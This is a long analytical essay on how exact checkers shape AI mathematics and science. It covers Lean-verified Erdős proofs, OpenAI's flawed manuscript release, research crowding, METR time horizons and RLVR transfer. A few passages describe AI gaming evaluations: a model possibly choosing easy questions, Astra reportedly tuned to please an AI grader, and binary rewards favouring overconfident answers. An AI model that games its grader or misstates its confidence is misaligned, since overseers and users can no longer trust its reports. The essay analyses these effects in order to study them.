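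| 548 | A graph with enough edges contains every tree of a given size | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | For every fraction from 1 up to 2, forbidding some two-colorable graph limits the edges to about $n$ to that power | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

All the attempts together used over $220,000 of computing, compared with about $20,000 for the original run.

Problem 1, which Erdős dated to 1931, shows how much difference a proof checker makes. It concerns sets in which no two subsets have the same total, such as {1, 2, 4, 8}. The largest member of this set is 8, which is half of $2^4$, where the exponent is the number of members. For {3, 5, 6, 7}, the ratio is slightly lower, at 7/16, or about 0.44. A discovery system could use this ratio as its score and search for sets that make it smaller. Any improvement would carry over to larger sets, because doubling every member and then including 1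 as a new member preserves both the property and the ratio. Before Astra, the lowest ratio anyone had reached was about 0.22.

But Erdős conjectured that the ratio can't get arbitrarily close to zero. Every individual set has a ratio above zero, so a system could lower the record for years without refuting the conjecture. Astra instead proved that for any positive number, however small, some set has a ratio below it. That is a statement about infinitely many sets, and Lean can check it.

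The low overall score is harder to interpret because a model may find a correct argument and still fail to write it in Lean, especially if the argument relies on earlier theorems that nobody has formalized. Epoch AI gives the extreme example of Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. An OpenAI model disproved it in May 2026, and the proof took 18 pages in ordinary prose and 1.2 million lines in Lean. Some of Astra's 66 failures may therefore have come from formalizing a proof, but we can't tell how many from the scores alone.

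Some of the questions also had to change to fit the format. The Hadwiger–Nelson problem asks how many colors are needed to color the plane so that no two points one unit apart have the same color. Mathematicians know that the answer is 5, 6 or 7. Since a model could only prove or disprove a statement, Adamczewski and Bloom replaced the question with three conjectures, one for each number. That change loses little of the original question. Other problems were vague enough to have several readings, and Bloom chose the one he thought best captured the spirit of the original.

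### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts that an unreleased model had produced, grouped into 372 families of related results. The average result took computing power equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. OpenAI also released Lean proofs of many of the results and promised to add more.

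Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, break down the 372 results. OpenAI claims to have fully solved 63 percent of the problems and special cases of another 27 percent. Only 78 results, or 21 percent, are counterexamples. Most are proofs about general statements, which AlphaEvolve can't produce. About 42 percent, or roughly 156, come with a complete Lean proof, so an exact checker can't have been a condition for including the other 216 or so.

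Lean rules out mistakes in the reasoning for the 156. But Leech and colleagues wrote that, as of 10 October, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements match the original problems. Adamczewski and Bloom had set their statements in advance and accepted only proofs of exactly those, so a model couldn't succeed by proving something easier.

People have to check the rest, and they soon found errors. Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI revised another fourteen manuscripts. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results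 to be correct or fixable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries mainly about the proofs that Lean hasn't checked.

This checking takes a lot of work. Adamczewski and Bloom describe First Proof, a project in which thirty experts refereed 39 AI-written solutions, with two or three referees for each. At that rate, the 722 manuscripts would need between 1,444 and 2,166 referee reports. OpenAI's model could take on problems that have no exact checker, but mathematicians now have to do the checking instead of a program.

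It is less clear how OpenAI chose the problems. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems to the model, in an evaluation it expanded after the model's performance on existing maths benchmarks had saturated. The 372 families therefore represent about 9 percent of the attempts. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve as well. Researchers could then see whether the failures cluster in certain fields or kinds of question.

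Several mathematicians also suggested that the model, rather than anyone at OpenAI, had come up with some of the questions, which were very specific or went against what experts believed. OpenAI did not answer *Scientific American*'s question about this, according to Infobae. If the mathematicians are right, the number of solved problems is a poor guide to progress on the questions mathematicians already cared about, because a model that picks its own questions can favor those it is able to answer.

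### Which of the solved problems matter?

Some of the claimed results would be important by any standard. One, from OpenAI's model, concerns the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the zeros of a function closely tied to the prime numbers. It would rule out zeros in a region where nobody had been able to. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* quotes Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University, who wrote, "If a human did this, it would be an instant Fields Medal."

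Other results matter less. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty of the manuscripts in his field and told *New Scientist* that only seven seemed notable to him and only one was formally verified, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Leech and colleagues count apparent proofs of 90 of the "top 500" open problems in mathematics, but AI systems drew up that ranking. Human Progress reports that the first problem AI solved in Epoch AI's earlier set was one its own author had classed as "Moderately Interesting."

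Bloom has a similar view of the Erdős problems that AI had solved before his test. He writes that many were obscure and needed only a straightforward change to well-known techniques. He names three clear exceptions, all famous problems with a long history of partial results, including the unit distance conjecture.

AI probably solved the obscure problems first because they were easier, or because few people had tried them. Checkability doesn't explain the pattern well, since Lean can check a proof of a famous conjecture just as exactly as a proof of a forgotten one. Exact checking might still explain why so many people test AI on Erdős problems in the first place.

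Bloom's 68 conjectures also went through two rounds of selection. Erdős posed the questions he liked and helped to popularize some by others, and Bloom then picked his own favorites from these. Seven of them concern Sidon sets, which are sets of numbers in which no two pairs have the same sum, a favorite topic of both men. Bloom calls his choice "very personal and subjective" and expects that every mathematician would have chosen differently. Epoch AI adds that mathematics is much broader than Erdős's interests, so the scores may not reflect how well AI does in other areas of mathematics.

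Every list of open problems also leaves out the questions that nobody has managed to formulate. This is the main remaining restriction for systems that write proofs. They no longer need an object to build or a score to raise, but someone still has to give them a definite statement. If the statement is in Lean, it must use definitions that are already in Lean's library or short enough to add. Formulation is also hard within a proof, which often depends on smaller results called lemmas. The mathematician Daniel Litt, whom Adamczewski and Bloom quote, often finds it much harder to work out what his key lemmas should say than to prove them. He considers solving problems secondary to finding the most basic situation that mathematicians don't understand.

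The Erdős test can miss progress even on a problem with a precise statement. If a model showed that one of the 68 conjectures implies the Collatz conjecture, a notoriously hard problem about a simple rule for whole numbers, many mathematicians would consider the matter closed for now, but the model would get no credit because it had neither proved nor disproved the conjecture it was given. Understanding a finished proof doesn't count either. Lean had already accepted Astra's disproof of problem 1 when Bloom, trying to follow it, reworked it in terms of lattices, which are regular grids of points in space, and found that version more natural.

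## Does cheap checking change what researchers study, and when is that harmful?

AlphaEvolve's list of problems shows that people take on problems they can score, but it doesn't show what they would have worked on otherwise. To find that out, we need long records of what scientists studied and what they passed over. The best records come from the natural sciences, especially biology, where a problem is usually convenient because someone has already collected the data or because mice have the same gene. Exact checkers play little part in these choices, so most of this evidence applies to exact checking only by analogy.

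### The genes that biologists skip

Humans have more than 19,000 genes that code for proteins, and most research concerns a small share of them. Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues (2018), in *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored*, tried to predict which ones. They collected 430 features of each gene, such as its length, the amount of RNA that various tissues make from it, and the electric charge of its protein. They trained a model on 90 percent of the genes and used it to predict the number of publications on the other 10 percent.

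The rank correlation between the predicted and actual numbers was 0.64, where 1 would be a perfect ranking. Using just 15 of the features gave 0.61, and biologists had already suspected that all 15 made a gene easier or harder to study with traditional methods. When the model was also given the number of papers on related genes in other species, such as mice and flies, the correlation rose to 0.87. Genes studied early also stayed popular, and the 16 percent that biologists had reported on by 1991 accounted for 49 percent of the literature in 2015.

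The popular genes are, to some extent, the important ones. Genes with the most attention were three to five times more likely to show signs of importance, such as a link to a human trait in large genetic surveys, but the difference in attention was 13-fold. Funding followed a similar pattern. A model given a gene's physical and chemical features and when biologists first reported on its relatives in other species predicted spending by the US National Institutes of Health with a correlation of 0.70. Adding 3,176 features about the gene's known links to disease raised the correlation only to 0.73. With the disease features alone, it was 0.43.

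The gene C1orf106 has the second-strongest genetic association with ulcerative colitis, yet nobody had followed it up until shortly before the study. This is good evidence that convenience influences what scientists study. However, what mattered was how convenient the experiments were as a whole, and checking the results was only one part of that.

### AI papers cover less ground

*Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) examines the use of AI in 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. A language model classified each paper by its title and abstract, and identified 310,957 of them, or 0.75 percent, as using AI.

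To measure how much ground the papers cover, Hao and colleagues used another model to turn each paper into a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar topics lie close together. They drew 1,000 AI papers and 1,000 other papers from the same field, found the center $c$ of each sample, and measured the distance from the center to the farthest paper:

$$KE = \max_i \lVert p_i - c \rVert$$

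They call this the "knowledge extent." Over 1,000 repetitions, the median for AI papers was 4.63 percent smaller than for the others. It was smaller for AI papers in all six fields and in more than 70 percent of over 200 subfields. A single unusual paper can change this measure a lot, but AI research was also more concentrated by a second measure that takes all the papers into account.

Hao and colleagues write in their abstract that AI adoption "shrinks the collective volume of scientific topics studied" by 4.63 percent, but their comparison can't show this. They compared AI papers with other papers, rather than comparing science with AI to science without it. If scientists would have written all the other papers anyway, the AI papers didn't narrow the range of topics studied. Papers that share any one method, such as electron microscopy, may also cover a narrower range of topics than papers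 in general. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause and effect.

Hao and colleagues think the main reason for the narrowing is the abundance of data. A topic's share of AI papers correlated with its abundance of data (0.24 before 2015, 0.36 from 2015 to 2022, and 0.43 since 2023), but hardly at all with its earlier citations or funding. However, they estimated abundance from how often titles and abstracts used words like "data" and "dataset," which papers that use AI may use more anyway. AI papers also covered less ground among topics with similar amounts of data, so data can't be the whole explanation.

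The study is only loosely connected to exact checkers. It leaves out mathematics and computer science, where exact checkers are most common, and many of its AI papers used older methods of finding patterns in data. Data-rich topics do resemble checkable ones in that researchers can hold back part of the data and have a program score a model's predictions on it.

The study also doesn't show that the narrowing did any harm. Across 252 subfields, the range of topics was almost uncorrelated with citations, or with a measure of whether later papers cite a work instead of the earlier work it built on. Hao and colleagues conclude that a field can be broad without losing impact, but the same result provides no evidence that narrow fields have less impact.

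### When a good option hides a better one

The best evidence of harm comes from an experiment by Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues (2024), reported in *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration*, in which 180 people played a game about searching for gems. In each round, five players faced five mountains, each hiding one gem. The players knew that each mountain had a 60 percent chance of hiding a topaz, a 20 percent chance of hiding a ruby and a 20 percent chance of hiding a diamond. In one version, a topaz was worth 1, a ruby 6 and a diamond 11.

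The players took turns choosing a mountain, and could see which ones the others had picked. Then they all saw the gems in the chosen mountains and chose again. Several players could choose the same mountain, and each would get the full value of its gem. In some rounds, the players also saw what was in one mountain before they started.

Seeing a topaz made no significant difference, and seeing a diamond helped a lot. But when players saw a ruby, the share of hidden mountains they explored fell by 38.6 percentage points. They were 56 percent less likely to find a diamond in rounds that had one, and the group earned about 5 percent less than if it had seen nothing, even though the information was free and accurate.

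The model behind the experiment explains why. Hoelzemann and colleagues give an example in which the gems are worth 0, 6 and 15, with chances of 70, 10 and 20 percent. A hidden mountain is then worth 3.6 on average. The expected earnings per player work out as follows:

| Situation | First choice | Second choice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing revealed, all five explore | 3.6 | 11.0 | 14.6 |
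| Ruby revealed, all five take it | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Ruby revealed, one explores: the explorer | 3.6 | 7.8 | 11.4 |
| Ruby revealed, one explores: each of the other four | 6 | 7.8 | 13.8 |

A player who explores alone loses 0.6 on average, while the other four gain 7.2 between them. Each player would like someone else to explore, so nobody does. This happens only if diamonds are neither too rare nor too common. If they were very rare, the whole group would do best to take the ruby, and if they were common, players would explore anyway.

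Competition weakens the effect of seeing a ruby. When at most three players could profit from the same mountain, seeing a ruby no longer reduced earnings, although players still explored less. When only one could profit, seeing a ruby had no significant effect, since most players had to look elsewhere anyway.

Hoelzemann and colleagues found a similar pattern in the search for genes that cause disease. In 1982, researchers found a moderate link between the gene APOA1 and Tangier disease, which causes very low HDL cholesterol. Many followed that lead, and nobody found the gene responsible, ABCA1, until 1999. Gardner syndrome, a genetic disease of the colon, received a similar number of publications, but early work on it turned up only weak leads. Researchers searched more widely and found the cause in 1991.

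The same was true across thousands of diseases. If the best lead before 2000 was of medium strength, researchers were less likely to make a later breakthrough than if all the leads were weak. The working paper's introduction puts the difference at 16 percentage points, with an average delay of 2.8 years, but its main regression gives 11 points and 1.7 years. The effect appeared in diseases that few scientists studied but not in the most heavily studied ones, as the model predicts.

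Diseases with medium leads might just have been harder to solve. To test this, Hoelzemann and colleagues relied on biologists' tendency to start with genes that mice share, because those are cheaper to study. Whether these genes include many medium leads for a particular disease is largely luck. Diseases for which they did also had fewer and later breakthroughs. One weakness is that the score separating medium leads from breakthroughs depends partly on how many sources support a gene, so a gene can score higher because more people studied it.

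Every mountain in the game was equally easy to check, and players were drawn to the ruby because they knew its value in advance. An exact checker doesn't provide that knowledge by itself, but a run of successes with one might. Once discovery systems have broken records on one kind of problem, researchers know that similar problems will probably yield moderately good results, and know much less about the alternatives. Unequal checking would probably make matters worse, since someone who explored a problem with no checker might find a diamond without recognizing it.

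### The art of the soluble

Peter Medawar, a Nobel Prize-winning immunologist, thought scientists were right to avoid problems they couldn't solve. He made the argument in a 1964 review of Arthur Koestler's *The Act of Creation* (Today in Science History). Koestler had complained that scientists don't seem to tackle the big, hard questions, according to a reader's review of *The Art of the Soluble* on LibraryThing. Medawar replied that if politics is the art of the possible, research is "the art of the soluble." *Proper Studies and the Art of the Soluble* (Taylor, 2008) quotes his central claim: "Good scientists study the most important problems they think they can solve." Medawar accepted that, as a result, some of the most important problems in biology were not yet being studied.

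The evolutionary biologist George Williams went further, writing in Edge's *What Questions Are You Asking Yourself?* (1998) that a problem has to be soluble to be scientifically important. His example of a problem that fails this test was how many angels can dance on a pinhead.

Medawar's rule is a good reply to anyone who thinks scientists should always work on the most important question, but it doesn't justify working on a problem just because it is easy. Medawar also wanted the problem to be important, and Farnam Street quotes his warning that "dull or piffling problems yield dull or piffling answers."

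A problem can also be soluble but slow to check, like Wei's question about the diet, or easy to check but too hard to solve, like factoring a 600-digit number. Someone who assumed that the checkable problems were the soluble ones would skip the diet and waste years on the factors. Solubility and checkability are much closer for an automated discovery system, because it needs a score. People can often tell that they are making progress long before they can prove it, so Medawar's defense applies to a lot of work that no program can check.

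### Two problems with made-up numbers

Suppose a researcher can spend a year on one of two problems. The first has an exact checker and a 40% chance of success, and a solution would be worth 1, so its expected value is 0.4. The second has no exact checker and only a 2% chance of success, but a solution would be worth 30, so its expected value is 0.6. The second problem is the better choice, even though 49 out of 50 attempts will fail.

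That assumes people would recognize a solution if they saw one. If they recognize only half of them, and the rest do nobody any good, the expected value falls to 0.3 and the checkable problem is better. More generally, if people recognize a share $r$ of the solutions, the second problem is better only when

$$0.6\,r > 0.4$$

which means that $r$ has to be above two-thirds.

Reviewers may also accept wrong solutions. Out of 100 attempts at the second problem, 98 fail. If reviewers accept 5 percent of the failures, they will accept about five wrong solutions for every correct one they recognize. If each wrong solution wastes 1 unit of value, the expected value drops from 0.3 to about 0.25. If each wastes 5, perhaps because other scientists spend years building on it, hardly anything is left. An exact checker prevents both kinds of mistake, at least for the condition it checks, which is a good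 reason to prefer the problem that has one.

The result is also sensitive to the 0.02, which nobody could know with any precision. If the real chance were 0.01, the second problem would be worse even with perfect recognition. Telling 0.01 from 0.02 by experience would take many hundreds of attempts, so a critic and a defender of choosing easily checked problems could reasonably disagree for a whole career.

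### When the lamp gets crowded

A choice that is right for one researcher can be wrong for a field. Suppose ten teams face the same two problems, and people recognize half the solutions to the second. A team working alone should pick the checkable problem, which is worth 0.4 to it instead of 0.3. But once one team is working on that problem, a second team adds only 0.24, because the first may solve it anyway, and a third adds about 0.14. If all the teams work independently, the expected totals are:

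| Teams on the checkable problem | Teams on the other problem | Total expected value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.39 |
| 1 | 9 | 2.99 |
| 0 | 10 | 2.87 |

The best arrangement puts one team on the checkable problem and nine on the other, which is worth three times as much as putting all ten on the checkable one. This result depends on there being only one checkable problem. If there were ten equally good ones, each team could take its own, for a total value of 4. Crowding is therefore harmful when researchers are short of worthwhile checkable problems, and an automated system that can try dozens of them in a few hours each could use up the good ones quickly.

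Hao and colleagues found some signs of crowding. Papers that cite the same AI paper cite one another 22 percent less often than papers that cite the same non-AI paper. Some pairs of papers that cite the same paper but not each other are also extremely close in topic, which suggests that researchers sometimes duplicate work without knowing it. We can't tell from this how much of the duplicated work was wasted, since repeating a result can confirm it.

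### Who gets paid for what

Crowding would correct itself if researchers got less credit for joining a crowd. In the gem game, for example, the ruby did no harm when only one player could profit from it. But latecomers in science often get much of the credit. Hoelzemann and colleagues cite an estimate that follow-up projects receive about 79 percent as many citations as the first project. In the example with ten teams, the second team adds 60 percent as much value as the first, and the third adds 36 percent. If teams received credit at the 79 percent rate, too many would stay.

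The problem is worse if rewards ignore value. Suppose every recognized solution earns one publication. The checkable problem then yields an average of 0.4 publications a year, and the other yields 0.01. Even if a solution to the other problem were worth 3,000 instead of 30, a researcher who cares only about publications would choose the checkable one.

Young researchers also can't safely choose problems by their average value. Someone who needs one success in five years to keep a job has a 92 percent chance of getting it with problems like the first and about a 5 percent chance with problems like the second. A large institute could spread that risk over many people, but only if it doesn't fire the ones who fail.

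Real rewards are not this blind, but several findings suggest a similar effect. Stoeger and colleagues report that work on little-studied genes could put junior scientists' careers at greater risk. Even exploratory grants, which don't require preliminary data, mostly funded work on familiar genes, and 5 percent of the genes accounted for half of the resulting publications.

Using AI also seems to help scientists' careers. Hao and colleagues compared scientists who began using AI in their third year with others who had similar citation counts until then but never used it. By the tenth year, those using AI had 24 percent more citations a year. Their work may have deserved the extra citations, but the difference still gives other scientists a reason to use AI too.

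### Forgetting how to judge

The share of good solutions that people recognize depends on how many people know the subject well enough to judge. If experts recognize 80 percent of the good solutions to the second problem, that problem is worth 0.48 and a researcher should take it. Suppose most researchers nevertheless spend the next ten years on checkable problems, the experts retire, and the share falls to 50 percent. The second problem is now worth 0.3, so avoiding it has become reasonable. Anyone who looked only at the new numbers would conclude that researchers had been right to avoid it from the start.

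Catalini and colleagues assume a similar loss of experience in their model, but there is little evidence on whether it is happening. Hao and colleagues found that teams using AI had 31 percent fewer junior scientists (an average of 1.99 instead of 2.89), but only 11 percent fewer established scientists. That could mean fewer people are learning the work. But the junior scientists who used AI were more likely to go on to lead projects, and did so 1.37 years sooner. Counts of papers and team members can't establish whether they had also learned to judge work that no program can check.

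Biology may offer an older example. Stoeger and colleagues found that the share of scientists working with model organisms, such as flies and yeast, had been falling, especially since about 2000. They list this decline as one possible reason that research on human genes has become so slow to change focus, because work on other species had often led to the discovery of new human genes.

### Will machines free people for the rest?

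A more hopeful view is that machines will take over the checkable work and leave people free to do everything else. In the example with ten teams, a machine that reliably solved the checkable problem would let all ten work on the other one, raising the total from 2.99 to 3.87.

A machine that makes attempts faster also makes checkable work more attractive to the researchers who use it. If a researcher can try ten checkable problems in the time that one used to take, the expected value of a year spent on them rises from 0.4 to 4, as long as there are enough good problems. For a while, continuing to work on them may be the best use of the researcher's time. When the good problems run out, the researcher should move on to other work, but may not if solving trivial problems is rewarded just as much.

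Biology offers one encouraging example of tools that make part of the work much cheaper: experiments that test most genes at once. Stoeger and colleagues found that single-gene studies citing one of these large experiments tended to focus on less familiar genes than those citing other single-gene work. Large experiments had also produced useful starting data for 83 percent of the genes that had never had a full paper to themselves. Hoelzemann and colleagues recommend that governments fund more broad surveys of this kind, which they call "floodlights." They also mention AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein structures, as a way to support research beyond the areas where scientists already have data.

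Hao and colleagues also report a small result that supports the hopeful view. Although AI papers as a group cover a narrower range of topics, the papers citing a typical AI paper spread about 3.5 percent more widely than those citing a typical non-AI paper.

Still, better tools have often failed to change what people study. Hoelzemann and colleagues name the Human Genome Project as a model floodlight, but Stoeger and colleagues found that, with rare exceptions, it wasn't enough to get biologists to explore new genes. *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline* found that neglected genes show up often in large experiments, but researchers shift toward well-known genes when they summarize and write up the results, and later studies do the same.

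Similarly, *COVID-19 research risks ignoring important host genes due to pre-established research patterns* found that early in the pandemic, researchers were still ignoring genes flagged by genome-wide surveys unless those genes had already been popular before COVID-19. It was too early to know how important the neglected genes were, and some follow-up work may not have been published yet.

In these cases, the cheap experiment had already found the gene, but no one was willing to spend time on it. In *AI won't fix a broken system*, the neuroscientist and journalist Tim Requarth quotes an analysis that compares speeding up science with AI to "adding lanes to a highway" when the real delay is a tollbooth. For the neglected genes, the delay came after the experiment, when researchers decided which results to write about.

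## Do models trained against verifiers lag on work that has none?

Verifier's law predicts that language models will be worst at work that is hard to check. Researchers have also measured this work least, and a model's weakness is harder to spot if nobody has a test for it. It is easier to tell when biologists neglect a gene, because anyone can count the papers about it.

### What the best-known chart measures

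METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, publishes what is probably the most widely shared chart of AI progress. It shows each model's 50% time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, define as the time people typically take on tasks that the model completes half the time. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, has the model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve to the results. One simple way to write such a curve is

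$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $t$ is how long the task takes a person, $h$ is the horizon, and $\beta$ is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If $h$ is 12 hours and $\beta$ is 1, the model completes half of the 12-hour tasks, 80 percent of the 3-hour tasks and 20 percent of the 48-hour tasks.

The horizon grew from 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, according to *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). The 12-hour figure is rough, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks METR had. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the suite that METR (2026) introduced in January were 8 hours or longer.

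A program could score every task in the original study. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin quotes METR's acknowledgment that automatic scoring tends to make tasks less open-ended and to reduce "the need for sensible value judgments." Lee points out that in many real jobs, it isn't clear at the start what needs doing, and people may disagree at the end about whether someone did it well. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calls the result a selection bias toward cut-and-dried tasks.

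The bias could hide progress as easily as failure. For example, if no benchmark measures whether code is easy to maintain, models could get much better or much worse at writing maintainable code and the published scores would not change.

A fair test would include both kinds of task, matched for how long they take people, and would also grade human work on each. It would have to allow for differences in grading too. Suppose graders accept 90 percent of good work and 20 percent of bad work. If a model goes from doing good work 10 percent of the time to 90 percent of the time, its score will rise from 27 percent to 83 percent, a gain of 56 points when the real improvement is 80. An exact checker would show all 80, so the model would seem to improve more slowly at the judgment task even if it had improved equally at both.

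### Tasks that call for judgment

METR took a step toward such a test on 20 November 2026, when *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported public models' results on skills relevant to AI research. The new suite adds tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, along with more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's coverage. METR now estimates that time horizons double about every 3.6 months. At that rate they grow about tenfold in a year, compared with eightfold at the four-month doubling time on the earlier chart.

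The judgment tasks went less well. In one, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored them. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of them useful. But it also quotes METR as rating newer models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These statements are hard to reconcile unless a design can clear the bar without being useful to METR. METR's ratings are the better guide, since they at least distinguish newer models from older ones.

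A count of useful designs can also make steady progress look like no progress. Suppose the quality of a model's designs rises by one point a year, from 3 to 7, and METR's staff would use anything that scores at least 6. They would find no useful designs for three years and then suddenly many.

In another task, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The task tests whether a model could serve as a verifier for work that has no exact checker. If a model misjudges arguments, training another model on its scores would reward some bad arguments.

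These results support the claim that models are worse at judgment than at coding, but not the stronger claim that models can't improve without an exact checker, because the ratings for evaluation design rose within a year. We can't tell whether this improvement was slower than the growth in time horizon, since a move from "clearly below" to "borderline above" can't be converted into a doubling time. METR researcher Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

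It would also help to know how people do on the same task. Designing a good evaluation is hard enough that an experienced researcher might reject most proposals from competent colleagues. A model's low success rate is evidence of a gap only if people would have done better in a similar amount of time.

### Does practice in maths help with law?

Even if labs reward only checkable work, models might get better at other work through transfer. In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) looked for this transfer in 14 open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Each model's developers had trained it with reinforcement learning and disclosed the kind of data they used. Hu and colleagues compared each model's scores with those of the model it was trained from, using 16 benchmarks in maths, code and "general reasoning," a category that covers medicine, law, finance and checking facts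 against tables.

On the kinds of task a model had trained on, accuracy rose by an average of 3.57 percentage points. On the other kinds, it fell by 1.48 points. The individual results vary far more than those averages suggest:

| Model | Trained on | Change on those tasks (points) | Change on other tasks (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR, 1.5B | Maths | +5.4 | +1.7 |
| STILL-3, 1.5B | Maths | +4.3 | −1.3 |
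| Absolute Zero Reasoner, 3B | Code | −6.3 | +2.6 |
| Absolute Zero Reasoner, 7B | Code | +30.1 | −23.3 |
| Eurus-2, 7B | Code and maths | +30.0 | +46.3 |

DeepScaleR and STILL-3 started from the same model and both trained on maths, but on other tasks one improved slightly and one got slightly worse. The two sizes of Absolute Zero Reasoner show opposite patterns. Eurus-2 gained most on tasks it hadn't trained on, perhaps because it started from a specialist maths model that did badly at everything else. Without Eurus-2, the average change on other tasks would be about −5.2 points instead of −1.48.

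Six of the 14 models got worse even at the kinds of task they had trained on, so some of the losses elsewhere may just reflect training that went badly. Also, not all 14 are clear cases of RLVR, since one, for example, trained on chat.

Hu and colleagues therefore trained three copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model themselves, using the same settings for each. They trained one on 40,000 maths problems, one on 40,000 coding problems and one on 40,000 general reasoning questions. None improved significantly outside its own domain, and the maths and code copies got significantly worse there.

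Transfer was weaker between some domains than others. Among the 14 existing models, training on maths helped with code and vice versa. Training on general reasoning helped with both, but neither maths nor code training helped with general reasoning. Hu and colleagues think this is because maths and code have fixed logical steps, whereas legal and financial questions often require interpreting a long document or weighing conflicting evidence.

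Hu and colleagues found that RLVR training in one checkable subject often fails to help a model with another. This isn't direct evidence that RLVR leaves models weak at work without an exact checker, because the study scored all 16 benchmarks for accuracy, including the medical and legal ones. A multiple-choice question about a drug has a correct answer, just as an algebra problem does. It would be odd if training in maths helped more with writing a legal strategy than with answering legal questions, but the study didn't compare the two.

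### Small models and large ones

The obvious objection is that these models are tiny compared with the ones people use. Each copy in the experiment saw its 40,000 problems once, in 625 batches of 64. The largest labs can train for much longer and on many subjects at once, and a wide enough mixture would leave few subjects completely unfamiliar. A larger model might also learn habits that are useful in any subject, such as checking its own work, but we can't learn whether it does from an experiment on a small model.

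OpenAI published a measure of how well its models predict text before any reinforcement learning, which provides some indirect evidence about large models. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi notes that this measure barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. He concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from later stages of training and the shift to reasoning models.

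If he is right, any improvement in those years on work that no program can check must also have come mostly from those later stages. Those stages are then less likely to have helped only with maths and code. But they include training on human preferences and examples as well as RLVR, so we can't tell how much of the improvement transferred from RLVR. The measure may also be unreliable, because OpenAI changed how its models divide text into pieces during this period and says it used a small amount of text for the measurement.

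According to Zvi, text prediction at OpenAI began to improve again with GPT-5.3. This makes newer results harder to interpret, because better text prediction could help a model with almost anything. If the same happened at Anthropic, Opus 5.5 may be better at designing evaluations than its predecessors for reasons unrelated to transfer from checkable tasks.

### What a right-or-wrong reward costs

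Training on checkable tasks can also damage abilities a model already had. The larger Absolute Zero Reasoner lost 23 points outside its domain, and the model in *Tulu 3* scored slightly lower on safety tests. Calibration is also at risk. A well-calibrated model is right about 70 percent of the time when it answers with 70 percent confidence.

A reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else doesn't reward a model for being well calibrated. Suppose the model has a 30 percent chance of getting a question right. Its expected reward is 0.3 if it answers and 0 if it says it doesn't know. Presenting the answer as a guess or as a certainty makes no difference to the reward. Training therefore favors answering every question, and the reward does nothing to preserve any honesty about doubt the model had before.

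A lab could fix this by having the model state a confidence $q$ with each answer, and subtracting a penalty for the error in $q$. If the real chance of being correct is $p$ and the penalty is the squared error, the expected reward is

$$p - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2$$

For any given $p$, this is highest when $q = p$. In the example, claiming to be certain now earns −0.4 on average, while honestly stating 30 percent confidence earns 0.09. The fix works because a program can compare the stated confidence with the answer key. A lab can't write a similar formula for whether an explanation was clear or whether the model understood what the user wanted.

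Zvi thinks OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has this last problem. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, he writes that the model solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wants. Most of the feedback he saw was negative, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had more work to do to make its new models "nice to work with."

This is weak evidence about exact checkers, because Zvi collected opinions instead of running a controlled comparison and doesn't know what OpenAI rewarded. He guesses that Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which suggests that part of the problem may have been a different kind of verifier, a language model that grades another model's output (a model judge).

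### Rising together, or toward a lower ceiling?

By June 2026, people disagreed about how long such gaps would last. Anthropic described its models' capabilities as rising together. The philosopher Toby Ord expected performance to level off lower on tasks that can't be verified than on tasks that can.

These views sound opposed, but both could be right for many years. Suppose a model's score on checkable tasks follows an S-shaped curve that approaches 100, and its score on judgment tasks follows a curve of the same shape that approaches 60:

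| Year | Checkable tasks | Judgment tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 7 |
| 2 | 50 | 30 |
| 4 | 88 | 53 |
| 6 | 98 | 59 |

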